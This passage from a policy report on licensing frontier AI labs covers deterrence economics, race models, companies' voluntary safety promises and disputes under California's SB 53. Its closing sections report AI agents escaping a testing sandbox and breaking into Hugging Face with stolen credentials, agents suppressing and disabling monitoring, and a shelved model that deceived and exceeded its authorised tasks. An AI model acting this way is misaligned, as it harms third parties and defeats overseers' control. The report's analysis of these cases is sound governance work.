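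*Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) offers another explanation. In its model, a profitable core business lets a bank borrow more, and the bank can then make risky side investments on a scale that outweighs its reasons for caution. The Swiss bank UBS, for example, earned a return of more than 30% on the capital in its wealth-management business before the crisis, then built up a huge portfolio of credit derivatives in two years and lost over $50 billion in 2008. A frontier lab with a profitable chatbot could similarly raise money for a much larger and riskier training run. The chatbot's profits would make the lab's licence worth more, but the larger run would also increase the possible gain from taking the risk.

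Some further evidence suggests that competition causes risk-taking. *Franchise Value Matters* (2023) finds that Japanese banks facing more competition and low interest rates increased their lending to small businesses at rates low for the borrowers' financial condition. Besides reducing the number of racing labs, limiting the number of licences could therefore make each licence more valuable and its holder more careful.

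The hypothesis is also more likely to hold for banks than for AI labs, because a bank that fails loses its future profits whether or not an official proves misconduct. An AI lab that cuts corners could keep its licence for years if nothing goes wrong and nobody reports it. Since the evidence is mixed even for banks, a regulator should not assume that a lab with a $50 billion licence will be as cautious as that value implies.

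### Corners cut by mistake

A penalty can influence a firm only if the firm thinks it may be doing something wrong. Becker's theory does not require perfect knowledge, but it is about decisions, and firms sometimes cut corners without deciding to. A team may sincerely believe that its two-week test will find everything a four-week test would. Because it sees no breach, it does not weigh the fine.

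Overconfidence about avoiding detection has a similar effect. Suppose the firm in the illustrative case puts its chance of being detected at 5% when it is really 50%. If proof of a violation carries a 2% chance of revocation, the firm expects to lose only $50 million, a tenth of what it would gain by cutting corners. It therefore goes ahead, although a firm that knew the true chance of detection would have been close to indifferent.

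After a failure, it is often hard to tell whether a firm misjudged a risk or knowingly took it. Martynova and colleagues reject the explanation that banks lost money in 2008 because nobody foresaw the risk, citing evidence that mortgage lenders knew of the dangers and that prices partly reflected them. They add that if banks knew only that some risk existed, the most profitable ones should have been the most cautious. AI developers have less experience to draw on than mortgage lenders did, so honest mistakes may account for a larger share of their failures.

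Heavy penalties can still help, because they give managers a reason to pay for second opinions and internal audits. They help less when a firm is confident that it doesn't need these checks. Stigler notes that a first offence may be almost accidental and unlikely to recur, in which case a heavy penalty is wasted. A licence condition that required outside testers to repeat the firm's work before release would catch some mistakes, however careful the firm believed it had been.

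### Sanctions and rewards during a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds punishments and rewards to a model of an AI race. Much as in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, pairs of firms race for a large prize, and unsafe firms move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their own earnings. Over time, firms tend to copy the more successful strategy.

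When unsafe firms move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the firms are collectively better off being safe if the risk of disaster is above 33%. But without intervention, safe conduct prevails only if the risk is above 78%. Between those figures, the firms end up acting unsafely, which leaves them worse off as a group.

In this model, a safe firm can sanction an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge, but the safe firm also loses some speed. Strong sanctions reduce unsafe conduct in the middle range even if the punisher slows down as much as the offender. In the extreme case, both firms stop and neither finishes, so the deterrent threatens safe development as well as unsafe development. A government regulator could avoid some of this loss because it does not compete with the firms.

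Sanctions can also do harm when the risk of disaster is below 33%. If they are cheap and effective, they slow firms to a pace that leaves the group worse off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. This conclusion assumes that a disaster hurts only the firm that causes it. If the public also suffers, society may want caution at risks well below 33%. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the wider market and finds that audits backed by fines increase spending on safety but reduce the profits from using AI, and so might slow its adoption. The model assumes perfect enforcement, so it leaves out the uncertainty that makes deterrence difficult.

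Rewards avoid over-regulation in Han and colleagues' model. A safe firm rewards other safe firms by speeding them up, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. In the middle range, rewards usually reduce unsafe conduct no more than punishment does, and often less. They do better only when helping slows the helper a lot but speeds up the recipient considerably more. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown, as they think it is in AI, and sanctions when it is known to be high. Their reasoning is less persuasive for catastrophic risks, where the public would suffer much of the harm from waiting to find out.

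A regulator could offer a reward without spending public money. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), a model of ethics in the drug industry, suggests wider use of priority review vouchers, which entitle a company to a faster decision on a product. An AI regulator might similarly promise a quicker licence decision to a lab with a good record. The paper warns that technology firms may treat fines as a business expense if safety testing becomes too burdensome. In its model, once an industry has almost stopped complying, restoring compliance within a given time takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have.

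One of Han and colleagues' results bears on the choice between fines and suspension. They let the authorities detect unsafe firms with some probability and confiscate everything a detected firm earned in that round. This hardly changed the results, because speed decides who wins the prize. With their numbers, an unsafe firm racing a safe one earns about 160 from its products over the whole race, compared with a prize of 10,000, so losing some of the 160 matters little.

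Suspension takes away time, which is what the firm gained by cutting the corner. If a shortcut saves two weeks and the regulator catches half of all shortcuts, a suspension of just over four weeks makes the shortcut a net loss on average. This assumes each week is worth the same. If two weeks are enough for a lab to win the whole market, a suspension that begins after it has won would not deter it.

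Han and colleagues' model, like the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, has a single finish line, and its firms either always take precautions or never do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, criticises such work for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social setting in which firms operate. Real firms can also profit from second place, so they gain less from speed, and ordinary fines should work better than they do in the model.

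### Licences that unsafe firms would not want

A regulator might also design the licence so that only firms with compliant models would find it worth buying. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, model a licence as a contract with an entry fee and a cap on earnings. The provider pays the fee, the regulator tests its model, and the results determine how much the provider may earn. Under a good design, providers with non-compliant models stay out because they expect to earn no more than the fee under any licence on offer, while every provider with a compliant model has at least one profitable licence available.

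The fee and the cap together determine how accurate the test must be. In one experiment, the fee is 15 and the cap is 250. If a provider either passes and earns the full 250 or fails and earns nothing, a bad model must have no more than a 6% chance of passing, since 6% of 250 equals the fee of 15. For a licence worth $50 billion with a fee of $500 million, the limit would be 1%. A larger fee would make up for a less accurate test but would also keep out smaller firms.

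Singh and colleagues prove that such a design exists only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. The set of failing results must also be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Checklists often violate the condition on mixtures. Suppose a model must score at least 75 on each of two safety tests. One model scores 60 and 100, and another scores 100 and 60, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random will score about 80 on both tests and pass without improving either model.

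If the regulator rejects the mixture, it must also reject an honest firm's model that scores 80 on both tests, because the results look the same. Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the checklist with a single weighted score where it causes this problem. That removes the loophole, but it lets a strong result on one test compensate for a dangerous result on another. A regulator with access to the models could test each one separately, but the paper assumes that officials see only the service's outputs.

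The experiments were modest. In the one with a fee of 15, two image classifiers distinguished landbirds from waterbirds. The compliant classifier reached the earnings cap, while the non-compliant one, which relied heavily on whether the background showed land or water, could not earn back its fee. Most of the difference came from birds on the "wrong" background, such as waterbirds on land. Those images are easy to collect in large numbers, but evidence about a rare catastrophe would be much harder to gather.

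In the model, each provider's compliance is also fixed, and the provider decides only whether to enter the market. An established AI lab is already in the market, and the regulator wants it to improve its conduct, not just leave. Singh and colleagues also assume that one provider's returns do not depend on what the others do. In a race, a lab might pay the fee and accept an expected loss on the licence if staying out would let a rival take the market.

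## How firms have treated their voluntary safety promises

When a safety promise becomes expensive and no law enforces it, only a firm's conscience, reputation and staff can push it to keep the promise. Frontier developers have been in roughly this position since 2023, when they began making written promises to governments and publishing their own safety frameworks. They have kept many of these promises, loosely interpreted or broken a few, and rewritten some of the most demanding ones.

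### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to protect model weights from theft. They also promised to share safety information, reward people who report flaws, watermark AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The White House created no body to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

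*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own documents, public as of the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

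OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. The average for all 16 companies was 53%, but that figure includes firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which do not compete to build the most capable models.

The companies scored highest on the commitments where openness helped them sell their products. All 16 reported on their models' capabilities, and the eight that made audio or image models averaged 84% on watermarking. The 16 companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

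A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the reports on their models, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a firm has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. Some of the points were also generous. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what any company did. They do show how little an outsider could verify. Seventeen months after the first companies signed, most had published no evidence that they were protecting their weights.

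### The Seoul commitments

The promises companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 look more like licence conditions. The companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later grew to 20.

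The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the pledge. The test was strict, since a company could fail by omitting a single element.

More companies complied after the deadline. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates frontier models, included frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, six had published none, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken the commitment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks published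 or announced by late 2025 dated from that year. The deadline and the public tallies may therefore have had some effect.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the most recent count, covering nine leading developers. Seven of them signed the Seoul commitments, but two of those seven, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had not published a framework by the summer of 2026. Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so two years after they signed. These ratings of implementation rely partly on the companies' own survey answers, so they are weaker evidence than the count of published frameworks.

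A published framework may also promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the text of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic earned the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the field is young, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. None of the 12 frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Under most of them, the company "may consider" pausing development, and senior executives usually make the decision.

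### Promises that firms stretched or broke

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its total allocation never came close to 20%.

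OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. He also posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the report. Later that summer, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This differed from the original announcement, which had promised the computing power for research on superintelligence. Safety efforts across a company can include routine testing that it needs to do before selling a product.

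OpenAI's handling of a promise it made in July 2023 is the clearest case of a leading developer breaking a safety promise. It said it would give a safety team a fifth of the computing power it then had, over four years, but by 2024 it had closed the team. The wording gave OpenAI some room for argument, because the four years were not yet up and the promised amount would be only 2% of its total computing power if the total later grew tenfold.

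Google's case is more debatable. It had promised the White House to report on significant new models, including safety test results. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and within days made it available to all users of its Gemini app. It published a short model card, its version of a system card, on 16 April, 22 days later, and a fuller report later that month. In August 2025 TIME reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments as well.

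Google replied at the time of the release that the model was experimental, that it had already been tested for safety, and that the documentation would follow when the model became generally available. In August it told TIME that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models. The promise to the White House contained no deadline, so the delay did not clearly breach it. But for those 22 days the public was using a leading model with no published account of its risks. A licence condition could settle such disputes by requiring developers to publish the report before any member of the public can use the model, whatever they call the release.

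### Promises that firms rewrote

A company that amends its safety framework before acting has not broken it, but the public may face the same risk as if it had. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

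OpenAI therefore announced the change openly, but the clause follows the logic of the two-lab race, in which a careful lab loses to a rival that cuts corners. Such clauses are common. Google DeepMind's newer framework, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" enable a threat, and Anthropic's policy at the time allowed weaker safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

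If several firms measure themselves against one another, one lapse can lower the standard for all of them. Similarly, participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were much more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, defends the flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful firms. A licence that bound every competitor would remove much of the need for these clauses, at least among firms under the same regulator.

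Other revisions simply made the promises vaguer. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks.

| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace | Substantial acceleration over "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named internal councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
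| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to external testing | An option to show outside testers unredacted documents |
| xAI: contacting law enforcement | Immediate notification | "May notify" |

They found no clear justification for these changes. They add that a company might simplify a public document while strengthening its internal practice, or might have learned that its first threshold was badly chosen. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart unless the company explains its reasons.

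Anthropic explained its most important change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced the company's binding unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic did not promise to follow on its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute criticises this retreat but credits the company's framework with commitments to third-party audits.

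Anthropic made a less prominent revision in May 2025, shortly before it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded the change in its published list of revisions, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out how close it came to the launch. The new scope may have described more realistically what the company's security could achieve, but it also made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

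METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. A regulator that had to approve every amendment would have had many to review, and might have delayed useful changes as well as harmful ones.

The 2026 rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. That promise did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic could answer that signatories set their own thresholds, so it may move one without breaking its word, but that would mean the promise was never very demanding.

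The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Readers may therefore want to discount its grades, which ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The changes to the frameworks are easier to verify because the companies published both versions.

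### When firms held back

In April 2026, two months after dropping its unilateral pause commitment, Anthropic declined to release its most capable model, Mythos, generally. Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them without human guidance. It found thousands of such flaws, across virtually every major operating system and browser, and some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The company said in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict the release.

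Anthropic's restriction is good evidence that a leading firm will sometimes give up sales for safety. The company imposed it before the US government placed controls on Mythos-class models in June. SB 53 was in force, but its fines were trivial compared with the likely revenue from the model.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to be careful. Criminals who used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks would have exposed the company to lawsuits and demands for regulation, while the limited release won it publicity and the goodwill of large customers. Withholding a product also sets a lab back much less than stopping its research. Anthropic did not have to slow down in the race, because it could still train new models and use Mythos internally.

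On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

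These pauses count against the simplest version of the racing argument. In July the Future of Life Institute observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported a pause in principle, but only if other companies paused at the same time. OpenAI then paused twice on its own, for about 25 days in total.

But both pauses were short, and the first covered only part of the company's training. The second was a response to a containment failure. The company may have been acting responsibly, but it may also have had no safe way to continue. A licence condition on containment would aim to prevent such a failure, and would not leave the firm to decide how long to pause after one.

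OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model did not meet OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for an upgrade.

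Safety and product quality are hard to separate in this case, because a business will not want to give a model access to its email and payment systems if the model deceives users or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI might have shelved such a model even if it cared only about sales. Its decision about a model that pleased every customer but failed a test for rare, catastrophic behaviour would be better evidence of its caution.

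### Conscience, reputation and legal pressure

Many people inside these companies care about safety. More than a thousand frontier-AI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Leike gave up one of the most influential jobs in the field in protest. But his experience also shows that employees who care about safety cannot always make their company keep its promises. OpenAI had put two prominent advocates of safety research, one of them its chief scientist, in charge of the Superalignment team, and the team still did not get the computing power it had been promised.

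Reputation affects some firms more than others. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index between winter 2025 and summer 2026, after publishing a more detailed framework. Over the same period, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and did not answer the institute's survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, though he has an interest in saying so. Bad publicity seems to work best on firms that already want to appear careful, so a regulator could not rely on it to restrain the others.

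Legal pressure probably had little to do with the Mythos decision, but it may explain more of OpenAI's conduct in August and September. By then the US government had restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and OpenAI had had a safety incident in July. Its managers had good reason to think that another visible failure would bring a stop order or a harsher law. If that fear influenced them, the pauses are evidence that firms respond to the threat of losing permission to operate, a threat that a licence would make permanent. OpenAI has not published enough about its deliberations to show how much the fear mattered.

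Despite government pressure, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model and forfeited a Pentagon contract. It was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Fear of the law does not easily explain this costly decision, but the dispute was over what a customer could do with a model, not whether Anthropic had tested it properly. Over the previous two years, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from earlier bans on military work.

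A firm's written promises are therefore a poor guide to its conduct. OpenAI did not deliver computing power that it had promised, while Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model that its policy would have allowed it to release. Firms sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily, but this depends on who is in charge, how strong the competition is and whether the danger is obvious. Mythos could attack nearly every major operating system, which made the danger hard to ignore. Managers would feel much less pressure to wait if the only concern were that a shortened test might have missed something.

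### Two conclusions from broken promises

Many critics conclude that governments should make safety rules binding. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. Under ARI's more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and update them regularly. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety science advanced, but could not reduce the public's margin of safety.

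The record supports this conclusion most strongly for promises that firms rewrote. Under licensing, a company would have to ask the regulator before deleting its commitment to pause, so the regulator would not need inspectors to notice the change. Broken promises are harder to police. A binding rule would have given OpenAI's researchers somewhere to complain about not receiving the computing power they were promised, but someone would still have had to measure how much they received.

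Firms' record on voluntary promises is less useful for judging how large the penalty should be. If a firm gains $500 million by breaking a promise and expects $300 million of damage to its reputation, it will break the promise when there is no legal penalty. An expected penalty of slightly more than $200 million would deter it. An even smaller penalty would work if an official finding of misconduct did more damage to its reputation than an anonymous leak, as it might. The breach alone therefore does not show whether a firm would be easy or very hard to deter.

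Sceptics conclude that firms which evade their own promises will also evade the law. Some of the same methods would certainly work under a licence. OpenAI reinterpreted a pledge to one research effort as a pledge to safety work in general, and Google described a model that anyone could use as experimental. Companies could make the same arguments about a licence condition, and could afford excellent lawyers. A regulator would therefore have to define terms such as "release" and "safety research" carefully and set deadlines. Other methods would fail because a firm cannot rewrite a licence by itself, so xAI, for example, could not change "would" to "may".

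These firms have often changed a promise when they could simply have ignored it, which the sceptical conclusion also overlooks. Anthropic published its reasons for dropping the unilateral pause, and narrowed its security standard before applying it. OpenAI wrote down the conditions under which it might lower its safeguards. A company that did not care about its written obligations would not have done this. Established firms would therefore probably take the text of a licence seriously and work hard to influence it.

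Firms might also try to stop a licensing law from being written. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but by 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Disclosure laws have advanced further than licensing, and they offer a first test of whether firms treat a binding rule differently from a promise. Since January 2026, SB 53 has allowed California to fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, and critics have already accused OpenAI of doing so.

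## What happened when safety frameworks became legally binding

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) made safety frameworks, previously voluntary, a legal duty. It requires each large frontier developer to write a framework, put it into practice and publish it on its website. A developer that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the breach is. SB 53 is therefore the closest existing test of a licence condition, although the firm writes the condition itself and cannot lose its right to operate.

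### What SB 53 makes binding

The law lets companies choose their own precautions because they have most of the technical knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. This arrangement is partly meant to give lawmakers better evidence for later rules.

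Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The group wants a stronger federal law, but two later disputes fit its prediction. Both began when The Midas Project, the watchdog that had tracked the Seoul pledges, compared OpenAI's published documents with its releases.

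Lawmakers had also weakened the bill before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They exempted false statements that a firm made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some reporting categories to incidents that actually cause harm. They also let firms keep their risk assessments for internal use out of public view and send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

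The smaller fine probably matters least. In the earlier example of a shortcut that gains a firm $500 million, the expected cost of even a $10 million fine is only 1% of the gain.

A firm can also still rewrite its promises, which is how several of the most demanding voluntary ones disappeared. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, commits the company to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days of an update. OpenAI could therefore relax a rule, launch a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

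### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's older internal safety rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, according to The Midas Project, this rating required extra safeguards that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place before the launch. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

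OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the rule. It said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card released with the model.

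The timing of that clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. The company had written the rule and could have corrected it before the law took effect. Instead, it published its interpretation at launch, when a different one would have put the launch in breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI may still have made an honest drafting error, since it wrote the Preparedness Framework before anyone could fine it for a violation.

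Even on OpenAI's reading, the launch complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That is suggestive, but a high ranking doesn't show that a model passed whatever level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

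OpenAI's later framework describes a more cautious practice, in which the company has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. Under that practice, OpenAI would have added the safeguards here unless its substitute tests were good enough to rule out long-range autonomy, and outsiders could not judge whether they were.

The same dispute is unlikely to arise under the May framework because it does not list safeguards for each level of risk. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations", which the company tailors to the model and its deployment. The more specific rules remain in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says it will keep using, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires. The specific promises may therefore no longer be legally binding, though a court could decide otherwise because OpenAI also says that the two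 documents together describe its practices.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons, SB 53 gives every developer an incentive to write this way. A firm that promises four weeks of testing and carries out two has broken the law, but if it had promised only "appropriate" testing, the same two weeks would probably have been legal. The statute requires a framework to address certain subjects, but a careful lawyer can do that without committing the company to much.

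### The missing risk tiers

In September The Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three further breaches. The May framework covers four categories of model risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets three risk tiers for each category except harmful manipulation, which has none yet. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards did not mention the tiers.

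OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation. The newer document supports each side on different points.

| Point in dispute | What the framework says | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI must use the tiers | It estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", but reviews the tiers for each category before it accepts a risk | Mostly the watchdog |
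| Which categories it must assess | It currently estimates weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and is still developing an approach to manipulation | The watchdog, except on manipulation |
| Whether it must publish the tier | It publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch | Mostly OpenAI |

OpenAI can therefore argue that it never promised to publish a tier number. For cyber offence, the omission made little practical difference, because readers could work out the likely tier. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, meaning that it can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously, and the top cyber tier in the May framework describes much the same ability.

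The omission of loss of control is more serious. According to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess this risk, so OpenAI's older ratings could not make up for the omission. Yet OpenAI states in the May framework that it estimates the risk and publishes details of its assessments. If it published no details anywhere, it is hard to see how it followed that framework.

The missing rating would also have shown how hard the model might be to control. A model in the first tier for loss of control can finish complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A second-tier model matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection across varied tests. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out a model's escape from human control. A company might not want to tell customers that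 its product belongs in the second or third tier. It might also have a scientific reason to wait, because OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects them to change.

The possible penalty gave OpenAI little reason to settle the matter before launch. If a court counted one violation per release, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted the three tiered categories separately, there would be nine violations and a maximum of $9 million. Even if the state were certain to win, that would be 1.8% of the $500 million gain from the shortcut.

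### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

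The fullest public account of what went wrong comes from the State of California, OpenAI's opponent in court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

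By the state's account, OpenAI clearly cut corners on containment. It had deliberately left out or removed some of the safeguards it builds into its public models. Developers can have a good reason to do this, because they can't learn whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to attempt one. But removing these safeguards makes a lab depend much more on the sandbox and the staff who watch it.

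SB 53 was poorly suited to the incident. The law is about catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software platform is unlikely to cause either.

The models were also still experimental. OpenAI's framework applies to models it has released, and "in some cases" to those it uses internally, where the danger comes from a model circumventing oversight. The company could argue that a model in testing belonged to neither group. A licence that covered only deployment would have had the same gap.

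The state might still have found a way to apply the law. In a passage of its framework on insider threats, OpenAI says that it runs its models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning limited outgoing connections. California could argue that OpenAI did not follow its published framework, but OpenAI could answer that it had a sandbox and never promised that the sandbox would contain the models. The framework applies more clearly to a later disclosure. Boone reports that OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which is close to the framework's description of circumventing oversight.

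Larger fines would not have solved this problem, because even a $1 billion penalty has no effect on conduct that the law does not cover. The scope of a rule can therefore matter as much as its penalties.

### California's lawsuit

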